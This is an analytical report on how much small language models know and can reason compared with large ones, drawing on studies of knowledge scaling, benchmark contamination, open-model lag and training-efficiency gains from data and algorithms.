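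Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by 15.9 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. On the fitted line, a model with 3 billion parameters scores about 32% and one with a trillion scores about 72%. For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted the score better than active size did, which is consistent with the storage experiments. Letting a model reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average and nothing in the hardest tier.

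To see whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, Li fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density doubles every 3.5 months, time should have the same effect as a steady increase in size, and the score (as a fraction of 1) should rise by 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. The measured increase was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Converted back into density, the central figure means a doubling every three years or so. Even the top of the interval means a doubling every 14 months, about four times slower than Xiao and colleagues found.

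Li repeated the calculation for common benchmarks, using the scores that developers had published.

| Test | Models | Points gained per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.09 |

The two findings are compatible if small models have become much better at reasoning but hardly better at storing facts. Three of the five benchmarks used to measure the density trend involve mathematics or programming, a fourth tests reasoning, and only MMLU depends heavily on knowledge.

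The comparison between the trends is not quite fair, though. Xiao and colleagues follow the densest model at each date, while Li's regression describes the average model, and the best could improve while the average stays flat. Newer models may also decline to answer more often, and a refusal counts as not knowing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model refused 15%. If open models have also started refusing more often, their knowledge has grown somewhat despite the flat trend.

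Li's choice of questions also favours larger models. Li excluded about 15% of the candidates because a smaller model in the sorting series had answered correctly and a larger one hadn't. Some of those questions were probably ambiguous, as Li argues, but removing them strengthens the link between size and score. SimpleQA is a useful check because Li had no part in choosing its questions. Its trend is just as flat, though only ten models had usable scores.

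Li changed the scoring after two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that it didn't match the description in an earlier version. Estimates of individual models' sizes depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers, which Li then dropped. The overall relation between size and score barely changed, so the finding about facts in general is much more reliable than any estimate of a particular closed model's size.

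The trend may be flat because developers haven't tried to teach small models such facts, rather than because the models are full. Knowing a museum's founding year doesn't raise the benchmark scores that companies publish, and web filters select for explanations. Among 78 questions about things with an English Wikipedia page, the page's views had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of models that knew the answer. This fits the storage experiments, in which models learned a fact better the more often they saw it. A developer could therefore teach a small model more about museums by repeating pages about them, but once the model was near its limit, the new facts would displace others.

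### A 3-billion-parameter model at competition mathematics

The clearest case of reasoning in a small space is a model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open model that Alibaba had pretrained with an emphasis on program code, and changed it only through post-training:

1. **Fine-tuning on solutions from larger models.** Strong teacher models, which the report doesn't name, wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers discarded wrong ones. The model trained on all the remaining examples for five epochs and then on the hardest ones for two more. To count as hard, a problem had to defeat the team's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model in at least three-quarters of its attempts.
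2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised mathematics, then programming, then science. Training gave the most weight to problems that it solved about half the time, since it learns little from those it always or never solves. A further round of mathematics rewarded shorter correct solutions.
3. **Self-distillation.** The researchers collected correct solutions from the versions of the model that had come out of each round of practice, and fine-tuned a single model on them.
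4. **Practice in following instructions.** Programs checked requirements such as format and length, and other models graded open-ended answers.

The table compares the result with a slightly larger model and two very large ones. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench test programming.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
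|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |

VibeThinker-3B matches two models more than 200 times its size on AIME, but all three score too close to perfect to show which is better. On harder tests, the large models lead by 2 to 5 points on olympiad problems and by 10 to 16 points on OJBench. So the small model has most, but not all, of the large models' skill at such problems.

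Xu and colleagues also let the model make 32 attempts at each problem, check the main claims in each attempt, and choose the answer with the most reliable support. This raised its AIME score to 97.1. However, 32 attempts by a 3-billion-parameter model take more computing than one attempt of the same length by DeepSeek V3.2, which has 37 billion active parameters, so the small model no longer saves computing when it uses this method.

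A high score on a public test raises the suspicion that the model has seen the questions. The researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the benchmarks, then tested VibeThinker-3B on eight programming contests that the website LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Training had ended by then, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. Each contest had four problems, and the model submitted four independent programs per problem. Of its 128 submissions, 123 passed every hidden test, compared with 122 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 116 for Kimi K2.5 and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Memorised answers can't explain that result. But the results are weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of programming, because there were only 32 different problems, all of a type that is common in any coding model's training data.

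VibeThinker-3B does worst on GPQA Diamond, where it trails Kimi K2.5 by 17 points. Xu and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis much like Li's. They think verifiable reasoning relies on a compact set of reusable procedures, such as searching, checking constraints and correcting mistakes, whereas general knowledge covers a huge number of separate facts and so needs many parameters.

GPQA is weak evidence for this. In Li's data, models of a given size have improved faster on GPQA than on any other benchmark, by about 2 points a month, so limited storage can't be the main factor in the score. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by 6 points with only a third more parameters. Alibaba favoured code over science when choosing Qwen2.5-Coder's training text, and that may explain as much of VibeThinker's weakness on GPQA as size does. A test of plain recall such as SimpleQA would separate the two explanations,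 but the VibeThinker report doesn't include one.

### What post-training adds to the base model

VibeThinker was probably cheap to post-train. Bug's *Laži i AI benchmarci* reports that post-training its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor cost just under $8,000. That figure excludes pretraining, which Alibaba had already paid for.

Alibaba describes training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens and then the Coder versions on a further 5.5 trillion. For 3 billion parameters, the usual formula gives

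C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (23.5 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 290,000 hours for this computation, which would cost nearly $600,000 at $2 an hour. The base model was trained on about 7,800 tokens per parameter, nearly 400 times the Chinchilla ratio.

DeepSeek's V3, on which V3.2 builds, has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its pretraining. DeepSeek's model has more than 200 times as many total parameters as VibeThinker-3B but took about eight times as much compute to pretrain, so the small model saves much more memory than training compute. Neither compute figure includes post-training, and VibeThinker's also leaves out the compute used for its teachers.

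It is harder to establish how much of its ability was already in the base model. Two studies from 2025 suggest that a model can have a lot of mathematical ability that its ordinary answers don't reveal. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems with long worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%. Using all 59,000 examples they had collected, instead of the best 1,000, raised it to only 53%, a difference of one problem. The model trained on 1,000 examples reached 57% when they made it keep reasoning for longer.

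In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a newer Qwen model on 817 examples, and it scored 57% on the same test. An older Qwen model of the same size, fine-tuned on the same examples, solved only about 10% of the problems. The difference must therefore come from earlier training, and Alibaba had trained the newer model on far more mathematical text.

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text the Qwen models were pretrained on. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LittleLearner* by filtering the pretraining text themselves. They kept only FineWeb-Edu documents suitable for an American primary school, up to Grade 5, when pupils are about ten or eleven. They used word lists, two classifiers and a search for mathematical symbols to remove more advanced material. When they ran the same filter on 6,000 more advanced passages from another collection, it let through 149,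 of which only three contained ideas from beyond primary school.

LittleLearner is a 5-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting 88 billion tokens. A second model of the same design was trained on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. LittleLearner correctly describes gravity as a force that pulls everything down, but it describes Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces". The two models do about equally well on primary-school mathematics, but LittleLearner does much worse on Grade 8 problems.

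The researchers tried several ways to close that gap:

- **More parameters.** Versions with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters improved steadily on primary-school problems and a little on Grades 6 and 7. All three stayed close to zero on Grade 8.
- **More attempts.** With 1,024 attempts per problem, LittleLearner still solved far fewer Grade 8 problems than the other model. Li and colleagues give the share as under half in one place and about two-thirds in another, but in both accounts a clear gap remains, and extra attempts had almost stopped helping after the first hundred.
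- **Reinforcement learning.** Practice improved primary-school mathematics considerably and advanced mathematics only slightly. It made no difference whether the practice problems included advanced ones. The same practice helped the model with unfiltered pretraining much more.

If pretraining never covered a topic, the model gives few correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. But at 0.6 billion parameters, LittleLearner did better on primary-school problems than the model trained on unfiltered data. Li and colleagues think that leaving out advanced subjects helps a tiny model by freeing some of its limited capacity for simpler material.

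The experiment did not test fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions to advanced problems, the method that most helped VibeThinker and the models distilled from R1. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned LittleLearner on some 630,000 examples, all within the primary-school curriculum. Fine-tuning on enough advanced solutions would probably teach it some Grade 8 mathematics, just as Together AI's student learned to translate Lao from a stronger model. The ceiling in this study applies to practice without new material. Post-training that supplies new material in bulk does part of the job of pretraining, and the compute used to produce that material should count towards the model's training total.

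### Replacing stored facts with search

A small model may not need to store many facts if it can look them up. This works well for simple questions. In 2022, Izacard and colleagues at Meta gave an 11-billion-parameter model called Atlas a searchable copy of Wikipedia. With only 64 training examples, it answered 42% of the questions in a standard collection of real search queries, 3 percentage points more than Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no search. Menlo Research's Jan-nano (2025), with 4 billion parameters, scored 83% on SimpleQA with web search, compared with 38% for GPT-4o without search.

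Search adds only a little computation when a model is used. A 3-billion-parameter model uses about 6 × 10^13 operations to read 10,000 tokens of search results. That is about eight times the roughly 7 × 10^12 operations that a model with 37 billion active parameters needs to write a 100-token answer from memory, but the small model needs far less computer memory.

To use search well, a model has to notice when it doesn't know something, and small models can be bad at this. When Google's smaller Gemma models didn't get Li's hardest questions right, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97% of the time instead of admitting that they didn't know. The figure for OpenAI's small GPT-5 models was 3 to 4%, so small models can be trained out of this habit.

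Harder searches also require planning and persistence. OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) consists of questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check. Access to a browser raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.6% to 1.9%, while o1, a model trained to reason at length, reached 9.9% without a browser. Deep Research, a system that OpenAI trained to browse, scored 51.5%. Searching is thus mostly a reasoning skill, and small models have been improving fastest at reasoning.

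Skills seem much harder to look up than facts. When Li and colleagues put explanations of Grade 6 to 8 methods into LittleLearner's prompt, using primary-school vocabulary and a worked numerical example, its scores didn't change. Worked solutions to similar problems helped slightly with primary-school mathematics and not at all with anything more advanced. The researchers didn't test search itself, and a model with 5 billion parameters and so little training may be unusually bad at learning from its prompt.

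Search also works best when the question names its subject. A 3-billion-parameter model can look up the founding year of any museum a user names. If a user lists symptoms that fit a rare disease, the model can search for those symptoms, but the results may cover only common illnesses and give it no reason to look further. A model that has stored the disease's symptoms can recognise the disease without being given its name.

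## How far do small models trail the best ones, and can the scores be trusted?

On most benchmarks, a good small model now scores about as well as the best models did some months earlier, a delay researchers call the lag. However, most published lags are for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and many of those are huge. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware), and one recommended set-up has at least 64 AI chips. A short lag for such a model is evidence about competition between companies, but not about whether small models can replace large ones.

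### Models that fit on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500, could run a model as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch first worked out how large a model the card can hold. The limit was 40 billion parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 5090 and 28 billion for the previous card, the RTX 4090. The 5090 has nearly 30 gibibytes of usable memory. At about 4 bits per weight, a 40-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gibibytes, and the text it is processing takes up most of the rest.

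Epoch AI then fitted one line to the scores of the best small open models over time and another to the scores of the best models of any size. It measured the average gap, in months, between the two lines.

| Measure | What it is based on | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam-like questions | 7.3 months |
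| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Votes by people who compare two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, because LM Arena has no fixed set of questions for developers to prepare for. The best small model there, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 1,382, compared with 1,461 for OpenAI's GPT-5. By the usual formula for such ratings, it would win about 39% of votes against GPT-5. Small models were also catching up, gaining about 125 points a year while the best models gained 80.

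The size limit would be lower for reasoning models, which can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI assumed texts of 8,000 tokens, which need 6.6 gibibytes of memory. Texts of 20,000 tokens need about 15 gibibytes, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, had no newer estimate for gaming cards by late October 2026. The best recent evidence is the score of Qwen3.8-27B, the model that learned Lao from a larger one, which fits on either card. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that it scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point less than two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the index, had put GPT-5.5 at 55 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April, so Qwen3.8-27B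 was at least about four months behind, and possibly much more.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a much worse figure in September. It put the best open model that runs on one chip at 40 points, 23 below the leader, according to Tom's Hardware. A 27-billion-parameter model easily fits on one chip, so Mozilla probably left out Qwen3.8-27B.

### Open-weight models of any size

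Several groups have measured how far the best open models of any size trail the frontier in 2026. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index and made a separate index for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models from different years.

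| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Uncertainty in the scores therefore favours the open model. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight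 and a half months apart.

Raschka's three-month figure is the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, 64 days after the first closed model with the same score came out. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows daily until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka measured it at 93 days. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period.

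AISI's cybersecurity figure was lower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is higher, but it comes from different tests and a different model, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

Open models take much less training compute than the closed models they catch up with. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scores 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150 and took about 11 times as much compute, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. Some of the difference may come from training on closed models' answers, which Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing.

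### Contamination and training for the test

These lags are accurate only if models with equal scores are equally capable. One reason they may not be is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or close copies of them in the training text. The model can then recall answers without being able to work them out. Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training text for runs of words from the benchmark, but this misses paraphrased questions. In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on paraphrased test questions, and it matched GPT-4 on MMLU.

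Meta's experiment with GSM8K showed that training on problems that merely resemble a test's questions also raises scores. The improvement can be real, but may not extend to problems that look different or to mathematics where answers are hard to check.

The best-known experiment on contamination also used GSM8K. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. They matched the new problems to those in GSM8K by number of steps, size of the answers and the share that people could solve. A model that had really learned the mathematics should do equally well on both sets.

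Some models scored up to 13 percentage points lower on the new problems in the first version of the study, and up to 8 points lower in a later revision. Microsoft's phi models and Mistral's models lost points at almost every size, while the leading closed models lost few or none. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more points, which suggests that some of those problems were in their training data.

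But the drops were small compared with the scores. In the first version, Microsoft's Phi-3 lost almost 10 points but still solved over 68% of the new problems, about as many as a model with nearly 35 times as many parameters. So contamination inflated small models' scores but didn't account for most of their performance. More recently, VibeThinker-3B's success in programming contests held after its training supports the same conclusion.

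People can misjudge small models too. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of facts, programming and general knowledge, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned its confident, well-organised style, and the workers often didn't notice when the content was wrong.

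More imitation data hardly helped on tasks that the data didn't cover, whereas a larger base model did help. Training on ChatGPT's answers to one type of factual question clearly improved the models on that type. This is consistent with the later success of the models distilled from R1, which trained on many worked solutions and improved most on mathematics.

### Tests with private questions

Developers can't train on a benchmark's questions if nobody outside the testing organisation has seen them. Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, compared the lag of open models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. When an open model first reached a threshold, they counted the months since a closed model had first done so. R1, for example, reached several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's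 o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier.

About 110 such crossings gave a current lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag on both was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Private tests may overstate how far open models lag. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and if this access helped its models, it made the lag look longer. Ihle and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the lag in real work is longer than private tests show. A private test prevents developers from training on its questions, but they can still train on the same kind of task.

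Small models' lag could also be longer on private questions. If it grew by the same factor, the 6 or 7 months that Epoch AI found on benchmarks would become about a year, close to the lag on LM Arena. This is a guess, because most of the open models in this comparison were large.

Kimi K3's results vary widely by test. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes it as close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in mathematics and in an independent hacking test. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that its published scores all come from its highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than closed models need in similar tests. He guesses that the model is about six months behind overall.

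### Long and unfamiliar tasks

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private tests, explicitly to prevent gaming, and dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly perfect scores. In October it based 60% of its index on private questions or answers. The best open model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, but Artificial Analysis had also added new, harder tasks at the same time, many of which require a model to work through many steps with software tools.

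| Test | Task | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software well enough for its maintainer to accept | 46% | 28% |
| CritPt v2, hard part | Solve research-level physics problems | 72% | 45% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research on a computer | 63% | 34% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions | 68% | 37% |

The two widest gaps are on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis doesn't describe as private, so the difficulty of the new tasks probably matters as well as their secrecy. Open models don't trail on every long task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test of work on a computer, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, higher than every closed model.

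Most of the open-weight scores in the table come from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights. The best downloadable models scored 32 on the whole index, compared with 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. If Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8-27B, that model scored no higher than 32. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the best downloadable model solved 13% of the tasks, and most open models solved under 10%.

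Comparing models from one company isolates the effect of size somewhat better. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but Haiku is its line of small models. At the highest effort setting, Haiku 5.5 scored 36 on the index and Opus 5.5 scored 58. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Haiku solved 20% of the tasks and Opus 59%. Opus scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting, about the same as Haiku at its highest. The gap may be larger on long tasks because small differences in the error rate per step accumulate.

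Cybersecurity has a similar pattern. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures for its open model GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. But it scored only 54.4% on a test of building working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247. The two models would appear about equal if only the first test were reported.

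Epoch AI made a test that developers are unlikely to have trained for, using 60 photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. It reports that open models were about 7 months behind closed ones on this test, a longer lag than on most public benchmarks. Because the test measures visual reasoning, the lag may also reflect how much effort developers have put into images.

Small models can also lose more accuracy when a familiar problem is changed. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, lost over 65 percentage points of accuracy, while o1-preview lost 17.5. Size explains only part of the gap, since o1-preview was also trained to reason at length and Phi-3-mini wasn't.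 Both models are old, and reasoning training has since become common in small models.

### A small model trained for one task

Many users don't need a model that can handle unfamiliar work. A company that sorts customer complaints into 20 categories only needs a model to do that, and it can test the model on its own complaints. Contamination then matters much less, because the company is testing the model on the same task it will use it for.

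In *LoRA Land* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues at Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning, measured how well small models do when fine-tuned for a single task. They fine-tuned ten open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, separately for each of 31 tasks, such as classifying text, extracting names and answering questions about a passage. They used LoRA, a method that needs little memory because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

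Of the 310 resulting models, 224 did better than GPT-4 on their task, and the average lead was about 10 points. The best small model beat GPT-4 on 25 of the 31 tasks. GPT-4 had no fine-tuning and saw at most one example in its prompt, so the comparison favoured the small models, but a company with its own training examples faces a similar choice. GPT-4 mostly stayed ahead on broader tasks, such as writing Python programs and answering MMLU questions, where a few thousand examples can't cover everything the model might need to know.

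A general small model can also be good enough when a person supervises it closely. One programmer who commented on the analysis by Ihle and colleagues has access to Claude Opus 4.6 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, and sometimes chooses the smaller model. The smaller model automates much of the boring work but needs so much checking that the programmer still understands the code.

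## How much of the progress in training efficiency came from data?

Small models can match older large ones partly because developers now get better results from each unit of training compute. They have improved their training text, model designs and training methods, and it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

### Why the remainder is called "algorithmic"

Researchers measure progress in training efficiency by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. Efficiency therefore includes any improvement that more compute doesn't explain.

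The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as three separate drivers of progress, and estimates that training datasets grow about 2.5-fold a year. The amount of text already counts as compute, because the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, includes the number of tokens (D). The formula leaves out the quality of the text, so gains from better text are grouped with gains from better model designs in the progress that compute doesn't explain. Researchers have usually called all of that progress "algorithmic".

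The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection of English text was known. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which efficiency grows every year:

L = A/(N e^(aY))^α + B/(D e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date. With each year, a model with the same number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) performs as if N had grown by a factor of e^a and D by a factor of e^b. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. The preferred fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year.

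Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, though Ho and colleagues never saw a gain that large between any two models in their data. Developers increased their actual compute about a million-fold over the same period, so compute accounts for nearly 60% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

They also acknowledge that their method can't separate better text from better use of the same text, since both raise b. In their breakdown of the progress from a 2012 network to GPT-3, 81% came from larger models and more text, 17% from greater data efficiency and 2% from greater parameter efficiency. However, Anson Ho, the first author, later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse data efficiency's apparent lead over parameter efficiency.

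The overall rate is uncertain too. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much to scale up after seeing how good their methods are. A company with excellent methods may use less text than a weaker rival trying to keep up. Comparing their models then makes extra text seem less helpful than it is, which inflates the estimate of progress over time. The fitted exponent for data, β, was about 0.04, whereas experiments that keep the method fixed give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so it could be nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole rate, a 2.7-fold gain per year would shrink to about 1.1-fold.

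Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could be in the opposite direction if the companies with the most text also have the best methods. Either way, he recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute and the method themselves.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

A later study measures performance by benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

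capability = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute adds to capability, and b captures everything else. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, since Meta trained each family with one recipe and one kind of data. The average slope was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise in capability from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

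This figure depends heavily on the slope, k. It would be fourfold with the slope from Llama 2 and twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1. The estimate excludes distilled models, whose training compute leaves out the teacher's, but b still combines the effects of data and algorithms.

Other estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates how fast the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. The result is 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the trends. Such trends often rest on a handful of models, and Epoch AI gives an example of how this can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about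 240 million-fold.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 20-fold (overall guess) | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | Everything, including post-training | 10-fold (overall guess) | 2 to 50 |

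A tenfold gain in training efficiency every year would compound to a million-fold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Anson Ho finds it hard to believe that better algorithms produced a gain that large, because the two models don't look that different. He considers two explanations: much of the gain may have come from better data, or a few changes in model design may have become more valuable as developers scaled up.

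### The argument that most of the gain is data

According to Ho, AI researcher Beren Millidge made the best case for crediting data in August 2025. Millidge argues that few algorithmic improvements have had a massive effect, while training text has changed completely. Developers used to train on barely cleaned web pages, but they now add large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text to build the abilities they want. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better.

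Qwen3 also trained on much more text, so some of its lead is due to compute. AI developers' spending on data is separate evidence that the data makes a difference. Surge AI and Scale AI, which supply training data written or checked by people, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it from these developers.

Millidge mainly argues that part of the efficiency gain comes from training models more directly for what benchmarks contain, and that the gain would look smaller on a random sample of web text. He expects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at tasks like recalling obscure forum posts, which nobody measures.

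He said his view was an impression from experience and suggested a way to check it. Researchers would train a 2022 model design and a 2025 one on both 2022 data and 2025 data, using the same compute each time. Comparing the four results would show whether the change in design or the change in data matters more.

### An experiment that crossed recipes with datasets

Patel and Han, whose 12-fold figure for data was cited earlier, ran a larger version of this test in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes covered things like the model's internal design and the algorithm that adjusts its weights, and ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered from a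 much larger crawl.

The experiment worked like this:

1. They trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and tokens.
2. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Loss wouldn't have been a fair measure, because each model would do best on text like its own training data.
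3. They compared how much compute the old and new versions needed for the same score.
4. At 3 × 10^18 FLOP, they also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once each.

At the largest budget, better data multiplied training efficiency by 12.0 and better recipes multiplied it by 3.7. Six years separate the first and last versions, so the annual gains were factors of about 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes.

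| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both, measured together | about 15 | 1.57 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 44 | 1.88 |

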